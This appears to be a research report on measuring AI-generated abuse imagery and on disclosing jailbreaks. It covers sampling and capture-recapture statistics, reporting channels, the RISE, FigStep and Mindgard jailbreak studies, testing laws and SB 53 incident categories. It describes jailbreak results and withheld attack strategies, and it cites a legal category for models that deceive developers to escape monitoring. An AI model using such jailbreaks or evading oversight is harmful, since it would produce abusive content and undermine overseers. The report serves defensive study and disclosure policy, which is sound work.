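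Surveys of online child abuse in general are still incomplete and inconsistent. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) found 19 additional studies from late 2023 to the end of 2024 that used nationally or regionally representative samples. Most surveys didn't record who the perpetrator was, and few covered sexual extortion. There were no representative surveys for South Asia, West and Central Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa. Definitions also varied. "Online solicitation" could mean a casual sexual question or a long exchange leading to sexual pictures, and some surveys counted messages that the sender may have sent to many people. A question about AI fakes would have similar problems unless every survey used the same wording.

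Since victims seldom know how someone made the picture, surveys also can't usually identify the model or show whether the abuser needed a jailbreak.

### Police records, incident databases and forums

Police investigations can sometimes answer these questions, since officers may be able to examine a suspect's computer and accounts. But police records cover only illegal acts that somebody investigates. AI-generated child abuse imagery isn't illegal in every EU country, for example. In South Korea, a wave of fake sexual images in 2024 affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to IWF. Teenagers may well have made most of the images, but a pupil who targets classmates is easier to identify than a stranger who hides his location, so arrests could exaggerate their share. The country then made it a crime to possess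 or view such images, which could increase recorded offences even if behaviour stayed the same.

NCMEC's figures on identified victims have a similar weakness. It knows of more than 275 victims, many of them harmed by someone in their lives who had direct access to them. Investigators can identify a child more easily when they have already found an offender who knows her.

Incident databases cover more kinds of misuse, including fraud and election fakes, and an entry may name the product involved. But they miss unreported cases and don't record how many requests or people the incidents came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for several ways of detecting and reporting incidents, so that one can catch cases another misses.

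Studies of abuse forums reveal misuse that no company can log. IWF analysts have seen offenders on the dark web, which hides its users' locations, warn each other not to use company-run services such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Some forums ban members who use them. The offenders fear that a company could trace them, so they prefer to run open-weight models on their own computers. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 custom models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

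This suggests that even perfect company logs would miss many of the most committed offenders. But the behavior of forum members who worry about being traced is poor evidence of what a teenager with a phone does, and NCMEC's reports show that other people do use company-run services for this purpose. It is also hard to estimate the number of offenders from forum statistics. Some threads about sharing models have tens of thousands of views, but one person can view a thread many times, and a reader may never make anything.

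### Researchers' access to public posts

Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted its answers in public. For most tools, they can see only what users choose to share, and they have to recognise it as AI-generated. Detection programs are unreliable for this. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the collections usually used for testing.

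Researchers also need the platform's data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give public data to qualifying researchers who study systemic risks. In June 2025, the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under this rule to build a system for detecting posts that promote nudify apps. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused because the application "fails to demonstrate" a connection to the risks listed in the law. Those risks include gender-based violence, so Marsh considers nonconsensual sexual images clearly covered. X had sent the same text to many other researchers. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual employees, but got no answer.

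This is AlgorithmWatch's own account, but it fits other evidence. X also turned down the Delft researchers who studied Grok. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several offences, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

Apple and Google made it fairly easy for AlgorithmWatch to get data on their app stores, where early tests suggested that the most obvious nudify apps were hard to find. Meta offered data under burdensome rules, some of which made it difficult to report harmful posts. These differences can distort comparisons, because researchers who can study only cooperative platforms may find little abuse and cannot tell whether the platforms that refused have more.

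Full access to public posts would still leave out much of the data needed to estimate how widespread this misuse is. Researchers could count advertisements for nudify apps and perhaps the pictures people shared, but not the requests that a model refused or the images that users never shared.

### Why a random sample finds so little

With access to a company's logs, the obvious method would be to review a random sample of requests. For rare misuse, this works badly. Suppose that 0.1% of requests seek prohibited content and 10% of those succeed. A sample of 20,000 requests would then contain, on average,

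$$20{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 2$$

successes. About one sample in seven would contain none.

Misuse could still be significant even if a researcher found no successful cases in 20,000 requests. If the true rate of success is *r*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)<sup>20,000</sup>, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches 0.015%. The researcher therefore could not confidently rule out any rate below that. On a service the size of OpenAI's, where people create 4 billion images a week, 0.015% would be 600,000 images.

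If a sample of 20,000 requests contained exactly two successes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 20,000, a thirtyfold range. To get within about 20% of the true rate, researchers would need to find around 100 successes, which would take about a million requests at a rate of two per 20,000.

In a sample of 20,000 requests with two real cases of misuse, a program that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would also raise about 20 false alarms. The early Grok studies could use samples of 20,000 because about half or more of the pictures fitted their definitions, but a sample of that size is far too small for a well-protected chatbot.

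### Looking harder where misuse is likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. Researchers group requests by how likely they are to be misuse, then review a much larger share of those in the high-risk groups. To estimate the total amount of misuse, they multiply each group's misuse rate by its size and add the results.

Suppose ten million requests include 1,000 successful attempts to get prohibited content. An automated filter places 100,000 requests in a high-risk group, which contains 900 of the successes. The other 100 are scattered among the remaining 9.9 million requests. If reviewers sample 10,000 requests from the high-risk group, they will find about 90 successes. Because they checked a tenth of the group, they multiply by ten to estimate that it contains 900, with a likely range of about 720 to 1,080. A simple random sample of 20,000 from all ten million requests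 would typically contain two successes, which gives a likely range of roughly 120 to 3,600 for the total.

The low-risk group is difficult to measure. If reviewers checked another 10,000 of its 9.9 million requests, they would most likely find no successes, but the group could still contain almost 3,000, more than three times as many as the high-risk group. If they checked 100,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 300. If they found one, it would be about 470.

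A filter that sorts requests by risk will tend to put a well-disguised jailbreak in the low-risk group, so stratified sampling can measure undisguised requests efficiently and still reveal little about jailbreaks. Adding a second, very different signal helps. For example, the high-risk group could also include every request from accounts that other users have reported. The Delft study had a similar gap among the conversations that its model had not flagged.

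### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals such as fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

If one list contains *n*<sub>1</sub> cases, another contains *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is

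$$\hat{T} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a hotline has recorded 400 people in a country whose images someone has turned into fake nudes, a victims' charity has recorded 300, and 60 people are on both lists. The hotline has therefore recorded one in five of the people on the charity's list. If it has also recorded one in five of all victims in the country, there are 2,000 victims. The two lists contain only 640 different people, so about 1,360 would be on neither.

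The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, but it often does. If the charity sends its clients to the hotline, the overlap grows, and an overlap of 120 would lower the estimate from 2,000 to 1,000. If victims stop looking for help once one organisation has removed the pictures, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of 30 would raise the estimate to 4,000. Researchers can sometimes correct for these effects with a third list.

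Lists of files would be harder to use than lists of people. NCMEC shares digital fingerprints of more than 12 million known abuse files with 78 companies, which use them to find further copies. Known files therefore appear on several companies' lists partly because the companies share these fingerprints. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, and an abuser can make a slightly different one each time. Matching the person shown would be better, but it requires more sensitive data.

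The estimate leaves out cases that had no chance of appearing on any list, however many lists are used. One example is a fake that stays on its maker's computer and that the victim never hears about.

### A study that would settle the question

No single sample could cover both company-run services and open-weight models, so the study would need several parts. The main part would be an audit of requests to the largest image, voice and video services over three months. An independent team would choose which hours to sample only after they had passed, so that companies could not tighten their safeguards just for those hours. The team would publish its definitions in advance and its results whatever they were.

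The team would draw ten million requests at random from each service and sort them by risk, using the company's filter, another organisation's filter built from different components, and user reports. Reviewers would check at least 10,000 high-risk and 100,000 low-risk requests for each service. At 30 seconds each, the low-risk group would take about 830 hours, or two weeks for a team of ten. If a request is part of a series of edits, reviewers would need to see the whole conversation, which would take longer.

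For every confirmed success, the team would then test whether the user had needed a jailbreak. It would send a plain typed version of the request several times to the same version of the system, including its filters. The original would count as a bypass if the system nearly always refused the plain version, and as misuse without a bypass if it usually complied. For requests that included an image or recording, the team would also type out what the file conveyed, to see whether the format had made the difference. None of these tests should release a finished picture of a real person, since the team only needs to know whether the system refuses.

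Only authorised organisations could do this for child sexual abuse material. The IWF already has legal permission to view, assess and keep such images, and the UK government is introducing powers that would let designated bodies like the IWF test AI models.

The team could measure distribution by comparing fingerprints of the confirmed pictures with those held by hotlines and social networks. Some encryption methods reveal only the number of matches, so neither side would have to show the other its list. The comparison may miss edited copies, so the result would be a minimum.

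A victim survey would cover misuse of tools that have no logs. About 8,400 respondents would be enough to measure a prevalence of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points, though only about 170 of them would be victims. It should ask victims how they found out, who they think was responsible, how far the material spread and what happened to them afterwards. Asking people whether they have made such material would be harder. In one technique, each person secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says yes on tails, so a yes doesn't reveal whether that person has made such material. But with 10,000 respondents, chance variation in the coin flips alone would typically shift the estimate by about one percentage point, an error that could be as large as the true figure.

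For open-weight models, the police and hotlines could examine a random sample of AI-generated files for traces of the software that made them. They would have to count files they couldn't trace to any software as a separate category, since offenders who remove such traces may use different tools from those who don't.

The audit would let strangers read private conversations, mostly those of people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers should work inside the company's systems, on computers that can't copy or send data, and see a random code instead of a name or account. Software could blur faces in pictures unless the reviewer needed to see them. A second reviewer would check a random tenth of the harmless cases and all of the confirmed ones, except those involving intimate pictures of real people. For those, the second reviewer would check a smaller share to limit how many strangers see the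 victim. The company could not promise complete confidentiality, because it would have to report any child sexual abuse material that reviewers found.

The team should release only totals, adding a small random number to each so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was included. One account can make dozens of abusive requests, so the team would also have to limit how much any account adds to a published total, and report separately how concentrated the requests were among accounts. With around 1,000 confirmed cases, a random change of ten or so would alter the total by about 1%, far less than the uncertainty about how many cases the reviewers had missed.

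## How are weaknesses in these systems disclosed?

Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to decide whom to tell and how much to make public. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately to the developer, who reproduces it and prepares a fix. The finder publishes only after the developer has had time to respond, so that users can install the fix before criminals learn of the weakness.

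AI researchers have borrowed the software-security practice of telling companies about a flaw before publishing it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) covered systems from two companies, which had at least six weeks' notice before the paper came out. Both reproduced the attack and began work on mitigations. But jailbreaks differ from software bugs in ways that make most of these steps harder.

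### Why a jailbreak is hard to repair

A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code. No single line makes a model comply with a disguised request, so the developer has to add a filter, retrain the model or block known wording. Blocking known wording may miss a new version of the same request, and a broader fix can make the model refuse harmless requests.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, illustrates the second problem. It tested eight open-weight models with written jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% for jailbreaks, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. One possible explanation in the paper is that these models recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it regardless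 of its content. Such a model looks well protected in a test, but it might also refuse an innocent request written in the same style.

Developers also have difficulty confirming that a repair has worked, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack succeeds in 10% of attempts, a developer who changed nothing and then tried it 20 times would still see no successes about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>).

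Some weaknesses affect many companies' models. In 2023, for example, the same text strings jailbroke several chatbots. Anyone who finds such a weakness has to warn several companies, and publishing it as soon as the first company has fixed its model would leave the others exposed. With open-weight models, the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

A repaired weakness can return in the next model, because the developer trains that model afresh or changes its filters. FigStep, an attack published in 2023 that uses pictures of text, still worked some of the time on GPT-5.6. A developer therefore needs to keep each known attack and try it on every new version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes giving affected companies full transcripts partly for this purpose.

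Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about repairs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the more urgent problem is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. This is compatible with a less optimistic view of repairs, since a company may stop one jailbreak quickly while related ones keep working.

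### Where a finder can report

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed or which one applied to their finding. Some people posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

The systems also collect very different information. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the exact model version and how the finder reached it, such as through a website or another company's app, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. There is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors,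 so a finder who wants to warn several companies usually has to fill in several forms.

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, are the best-known disclosure channel, but they don't always cover jailbreaks that produce harmful content. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. This division makes some sense for a security team, since a prohibited image doesn't expose users' passwords, but it could leave someone who finds a cross-modal jailbreak unsure whether the company wants the report.

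A report to the developer is only one way to disclose a weakness. The other common channels reach different readers and leave out different things:

| Channel | What it usually reveals | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | The general method, the models tested and the success rates | Often the exact prompts, and sometimes the code |
| Bug bounty | Full details, but only to the company | Most or all of this from the public, unless the company allows publication |
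| Public database | The product and a short account of the problem | Details needed to reproduce it, and anything nobody reported |
| System card | The developer's own test results for a new product | The test prompts, and weaknesses the developer didn't look for |
| Press announcement or news report | The product and some striking examples | The number of attempts and refusals |

A private report is the most useful of these disclosure methods for getting a weakness fixed, but the public may never learn that the weakness existed. The public learns more from a system card, although the company being assessed chooses the tests. Journalists can describe misuse that needs no jailbreak without giving readers a new technique, since the request is often obvious.

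Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to connect these channels. Someone who finds a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI then creates one standard report, with only six required fields, that the finder can send to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

The disclosure system follows a 2025 proposal for third-party flaw disclosure by Longpre and other researchers. The proposal broadly defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A jailbreak that produces a prohibited picture therefore counts even if it doesn't breach a computer system.

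Sending one report to many organisations saves the finder time, but each extra recipient could leak the weakness before it is fixed. The FLARE-AI reporting system reduces one risk by not storing reports centrally. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, but the system's creators leave to later research the question of whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

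*ADVERSA* (2026) describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It was published without warning the three companies, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. But a company can know about a technique without knowing that it still works on its current model. The paper also withholds its exact prompts because they could help attackers, and by the same reasoning they could have helped the companies.

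### What the RISE team released

Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose RISE program searches for ways to get prohibited pictures from image generators, had to make most of these choices. Their ethics statement commits them to coordinating with affected developers before publication, though it gives neither a notice period nor the companies' responses. It also sets out what they planned to publish:

| Planned for release | Withheld |
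|---|---|
| The code for reproducing the search | The strategies the search found |
| The test system they ran themselves | The final attack prompts |
| Judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury | Judging criteria for hate and suicide |
| Masked examples in the paper | The unsafe pictures |

The strategies are probably the most sensitive item. A company can block a single leaked prompt fairly easily, but each strategy can generate many prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies often remained useful outside the search that produced them and could give a later search on a different image generator a head start.

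Releasing the code makes withholding the strategies less effective, because someone could run the search again and find new ones without a specially trained model. With some money and enough patience, they might get much of what the team withheld. Withholding the strategies still makes misuse slower and more expensive, and it gives a company a chance to notice an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests.

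Without the code, other researchers would struggle to check the results. Kharlapenko and colleagues had this difficulty when they reran some earlier attacks. The judging criteria let another team measure success by the same standard, but the program also uses them as its target, so attackers could use published criteria to guide their own search. The team withheld the criteria for hate and suicide because it thought those had more potential for misuse.

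### How much should researchers publish?

The main argument for fuller release is that it lets others check the claim. Outsiders can spot mistakes such as an unreliable judge much more easily if they have the prompts and outputs. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, requires teams to publish their attack materials for similar reasons. Publication also informs developers the finder didn't think to contact and puts pressure on companies that have ignored a private report.

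Publishing exact prompts and ready-made code saves attackers work, and neither can be withdrawn once online. Publication does the most harm when an attack works on many systems or on open-weight models. If test prompts are public, developers can also train their models on them, which would make later scores misleading.

Maple and colleagues decided what to publish based on the worst realistic harm a release could cause, rather than the harm they expected. They published an overall grade for each model, but combined results across models for each category of harm. They withheld the specific attacks, prompts and code. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than combined results, because a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles to building them.

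For child sexual exploitation, by contrast, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that deal with such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish those results in future. This is a good reason to decide separately whether to publish an attack and whether to publish its success rate. A school or a charity can use a failure rate to see which product to worry about without learning how to make it fail, although an offender can also use it to choose which product to try.

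Publishing a wrong rate could damage a company's reputation or make a dangerous product look safe, so MLCommons won't publish results for individual models by category until it can attach margins of error. The current version started from only 24 prompts per category, and its automated judge made more errors than the team considers acceptable.

A compromise is to release two sets of material. *Unvalidated Trust* describes a public set with cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results, and a restricted set with full transcripts for reviewers and the affected companies. The restricted set can have a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the files, the code no longer matches, so a reviewer can confirm that everyone received the same files, though not that the original experiment was sound.

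Restricted access also works only if independent people get it. MLCommons keeps complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review of its attack code, which a member organisation carried out. That is better than no review, but outsiders might reasonably want one by someone with no stake in the benchmark.

### Does publication lead to repair or to imitation?

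Publication can increase misuse by teaching people an attack, or reduce it by getting the weakness repaired sooner. In a simple model,

$$\text{total misuse} = \text{successful uses per day} \times \text{days until repair}$$

Suppose criminals successfully use an unpublished jailbreak ten times a day, and the company takes 200 days to find and fix it. They will have used it 2,000 times. If publication raises the rate to 50 a day but leads to a fix within 14 days, the total falls to 700. If the fix takes 60 days, the total rises to 3,000. For an open-weight model, the higher rate could continue for as long as people use the copies they already have. Researchers who tell the company before publishing are trying to get a quick fix without the rise in use.

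Kharlapenko and colleagues report that companies have often blocked prompts that used to work on commercial image generators. They also tried 2,048 prompts that another team had released for an attack called DREAM. As judged by Gemini, about 0.8% got past DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. But that team had developed the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight model, and many may never have worked on either product, so the test doesn't show that releasing them caused a repair. FigStep's continued success suggests that publishing an attack doesn't guarantee a complete repair.

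The evidence that offenders copy published research is weaker still. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, describes two guides that the IWF found in 2023. The first, found in March, explained how to make child sexual abuse images with a mainstream image model and had circulated widely on dark-web forums. The second, found two months later, explained how to train models with existing abuse images. The factsheet doesn't connect either guide to published research.

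The misuse records published by researchers and companies also do not show criminals copying a cross-modal jailbreak from a paper. But someone who copied an attack would have little reason to say where it came from. AI companies could investigate this better than anyone else. They could count attempts that resemble a published attack in the months before and after it appeared, and compare those counts with counts for a similar unpublished attack.

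### Legal risks for testers

Testing whether a model will produce some kinds of content can itself be a crime. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. In some places possessing it is an offence, even if a researcher saved the picture only to prove that a safeguard had failed, and sending it to the developer could be another offence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material, although Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content. For such reports, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and tells the finder which authorities to contact.

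These laws can also prevent companies from testing their own products. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government explains that companies either cannot test whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material or face significant legal risk if they do. It describes the same problem for extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images. This makes it hard for developers to find out whether their safeguards and fixes work.

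The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives UK ministers the power to create a defence for authorised testers. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after Royal Assent, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). It covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has adapted it to do so. The offences covered include making and possessing indecent images of children, and creating, or asking someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult.

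The list also includes possessing a manual on child sexual abuse. Another part of the Act, not yet in force at Royal Assent, extends that offence to guidance on creating abuse images. A detailed report on how to make a model produce such images might conceivably fall under the extended offence, so a tester could need protection for the written findings as well as the images.

Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to test AI models, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees, and the regulations can make breaking those conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Strict control makes sense because a badly run test could create abusive pictures of real children, which could then leak.

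But the power protects testers only after Parliament approves regulations and a minister then authorises them, so a university researcher without authorisation would get no protection. These sections of the Act permit testing but don't require it, so a company could choose not to test. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

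Even when testers avoid illegal material, the company whose product they test can sue them or close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbours essential. These are commitments to protect researchers who test in good faith. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects certain employees who report serious dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law gives no protection from retaliation to outside organisations that evaluate models.

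### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act has two main duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in hiring and policing, to report to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

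Neither article lists content misuse as a separate category, but it could count as a serious incident if it led to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A fake nude that drove its victim to attempt suicide might qualify, but a company could argue that a single humiliating picture doesn't. A researcher's successful jailbreak would not normally be a serious incident, because nobody has come to harm.

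The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a much higher threshold. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

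The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Misuse to produce harmful content could fall only under the second category, catastrophic harm, and very little of it would. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A jailbreak that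 produced weapon instructions would become reportable as catastrophic harm only after the weapon had caused harm on that scale.

The millions of sexualised images Grok produced would not have qualified. The video call with fake colleagues that cost a company $25 million would not have qualified either, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold and people were directing the call.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public can't obtain the report through a records request. According to CalMatters (2025), state legislators and the governor can receive the contents, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must also report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. Its first report is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

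## How does disclosure shape what the public believes about the risk?

Most people hear about a jailbreak from a headline, which rarely has room for the number of attempts or the exact model tested. Coverage can therefore make a weakness sound more general, or easier to exploit, than the research showed. But the public can also underestimate the risk, because companies and victims keep many cases private.

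### "Easily tricked" at 13%

Ars Technica described AI models as "easily tricked" in its headline about RISE, a program that searches for ways to get prohibited pictures from image generators. But Kharlapenko and colleagues, who built RISE, begin their paper by calling successful violations on modern commercial systems "rare".

Both descriptions can be right, because "rare" refers to how often attempts work and "easily" can refer to how little an attacker needs. The team used a publicly available language model, without further training, to write the prompts. For each category, people supplied only a definition of the prohibited content and three to five one-sentence scenes. With the best strategies, RISE needed about 23 pictures per successful prompt on DALL·E 3 and about 92 on GPT-Image-2. A program can do that easily, but it is a lot of work for someone typing requests into ChatGPT, who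 would also have to find the strategies because the team withheld them.

The headline also leaves out the paper's other main finding, which was reassuring. Earlier attacks with reported success rates of around 30% almost never succeeded when the team scored them more strictly.

The paper's figure of "up to 13%" can lead readers to underestimate how well the attack works, because it leaves out Leonardo.ai and the categories other than nudity, where the attack was often much more successful.

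*Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026), a Swiss article that seems to be about the same research, suggests in its summary line that newer models are even more vulnerable to requests for prohibited nude pictures. The RISE results show the opposite for OpenAI's products, where the rate was 13.3% on DALL·E 3, from 2023, and 3.3% on the much newer GPT-Image-2. Newer models did do worse on self-injury and graphic violence. The adjusted rate for graphic violence, for example, was about 5% for DALL·E 3 and 19% for GPT-Image-2, although the team used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts. The Swiss summary could easily have come from someone who remembered that newer models did worse but forgot the category.

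### Up to 40 times what?

On 8 May 2025, Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI safety products, announced test results for Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models from the French developer Mistral. It reported that the models were 18 to 40 times more likely than comparable models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 60 times more likely to produce text related to child sexual exploitation.

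Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) compared the Mistral models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its text doesn't give an attack success rate for either, but the rates can be inferred from the ratios. The weapons test used 200 prompts, each combining an image with text, and 90% of the attacks on the Mistral models succeeded.

| Claimed ratio | Implied rate for GPT-4o and Claude | Implied successes in 200 prompts |
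|---|---|---|
| 18 times | 5% | 10 |
| 40 times | 2.25% | 4 or 5 |

Five or six replies could therefore account for the difference between 18 and 40. The report gives the higher ratio for both models in its summary and the lower one for Pixtral Large in its results section, without explaining the difference.

The 60-fold ratio may rest on similarly small numbers. The child-exploitation test used 500 prompts, and Enkrypt AI reports an overall success rate of 68%. If that rate covers all 700 prompts in the two tests, about 59% of the child-exploitation prompts succeeded, and the comparison models' rate would be a sixtieth of that, about 1%, or five prompts. One fewer success against the comparison models would have raised the ratio to 74, and one more would have lowered it to 49.

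Other details of the comparison are also unclear. The report names Claude 3.7 Sonnet in some places and Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, in others. One section lists the topics of the weapons prompts as chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, while another has chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

The finding still matters, because a model that answers nine in ten such prompts is poorly protected however other models perform. The 90% figure is more informative than the ratio, which can be huge simply because the other model almost never fails.

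A later study from the same company shows how much such ratios depend on the baseline. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) sent typed prompts about weapons to ten commercial models. Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to between 89% and 96% of them, depending on the attack. GPT-4.1 did so for 27% of plain requests and 84% of those that used a role-play jailbreak. Mistral Small was therefore more than three times as likely as GPT-4.1 to fail on plain requests, but only slightly more likely to fail against the jailbreak. Its failure rate was about 45 times Claude Opus 4's lowest rate, which was 2%. The May 2025 announcement covered different models, so the study can't confirm or refute the earlier ratios.

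The earlier study with 82,256 human ratings offers a closer comparison for the Pixtral models, although its prompts concerned illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour instead of weapons. Prompts with images succeeded 50% of the time on Pixtral Large, 9% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Pixtral Large was six to ten times as likely to fail, which is a large gap but well below 40 times.

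That study also casts doubt on Enkrypt AI's explanation. The company attributed the risk to instructions hidden in image files rather than to malicious text, but its report gives no results for the same requests as typed text. In the human-rated study, typed prompts succeeded slightly more often than prompts with images on both Pixtral models. The weakness may have come more from Mistral's safety training overall than from images.

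### From two models to "multimodal AI"

Enkrypt AI's tests produced only text, and its announcement mentioned "textual responses". The headline of a Euronews article, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025), omits that detail. The article makes clear that the models wrote advice, but someone who read only the headline could reasonably think they had produced pictures of abuse.

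The headline of Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info* (2025) applies a result for two popular Mistral models to multimodal AI in general (CSEM is child sexual exploitation material). Yet the comparison with GPT-4o and Claude was news because those models, which are also multimodal, did much better. Enkrypt AI asserted in its announcement that such risks "can be found in any multimodal model", but its report focused on the two Mistral models.

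Journalists can also correct companies that play a problem down. Mistral told Davies that it was partnering with the child-safety organisation Thorn on red-teaming for child sexual abuse material. Thorn said it was not working with Mistral on red-teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions. The updated article included both statements.

### One prompt and several news stories

In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, examined a viral prompt that made ChatGPT produce uncanny pictures. Its researchers changed a word or two and got much worse pictures, including images of nudity, gore and sexual violence, although the prompt contained no request for such content. The BBC reviewed examples and published the story in June.

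OpenAI replied, "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", and added that it has multiple layers of protection (The News International, *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts*, 2026).

The examples show that the failure was real, but they can't show how often it happened. This became a problem in July, when Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak also worked on Grok. When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can succeed. Both accounts can be true. If the prompt works one time in ten, for example, someone who tries it five times will see only refusals 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). But a prompt that works one time in 1,000 would also almost always produce only refusals in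 five tries, so readers need to know how many attempts Mindgard made to judge how easily someone could repeat its result.

Some retellings also blurred two separate findings. The new pictures showed AI-generated adults, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC story. Mindgard's earlier research had shown that ChatGPT could be fooled into making nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that weakness, and Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made with a different method. The News International's shorter account presents deepfakes of real people simply as another way to misuse the latest model. It omits the earlier research and OpenAI's attempted fix, so readers can't tell which test the claim came from.

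A reader might also mistake several news stories for separate discoveries. The BBC, Capital FM, The News International, Axios and IBTimes UK (*OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*) all relied on one company's research. The BBC's review of examples and Axios's failed attempts added some independent checking, but neither was a second study.

### A "skeleton key" tested on BLIP-2

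*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a press release from Florida International University, begins with a picture of a panda. It warns that such a picture can act like a skeleton key to "your business's AI agent" and get past safeguards.

Zimmerman names only one tested model, BLIP-2, a 2023 Salesforce model that Zimmerman says researchers and developers use. An altered picture of a stoplight led BLIP-2 to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. The release also mentions small models of the kind that handle accounting or customer service for small businesses, but it describes no test on a working business agent.

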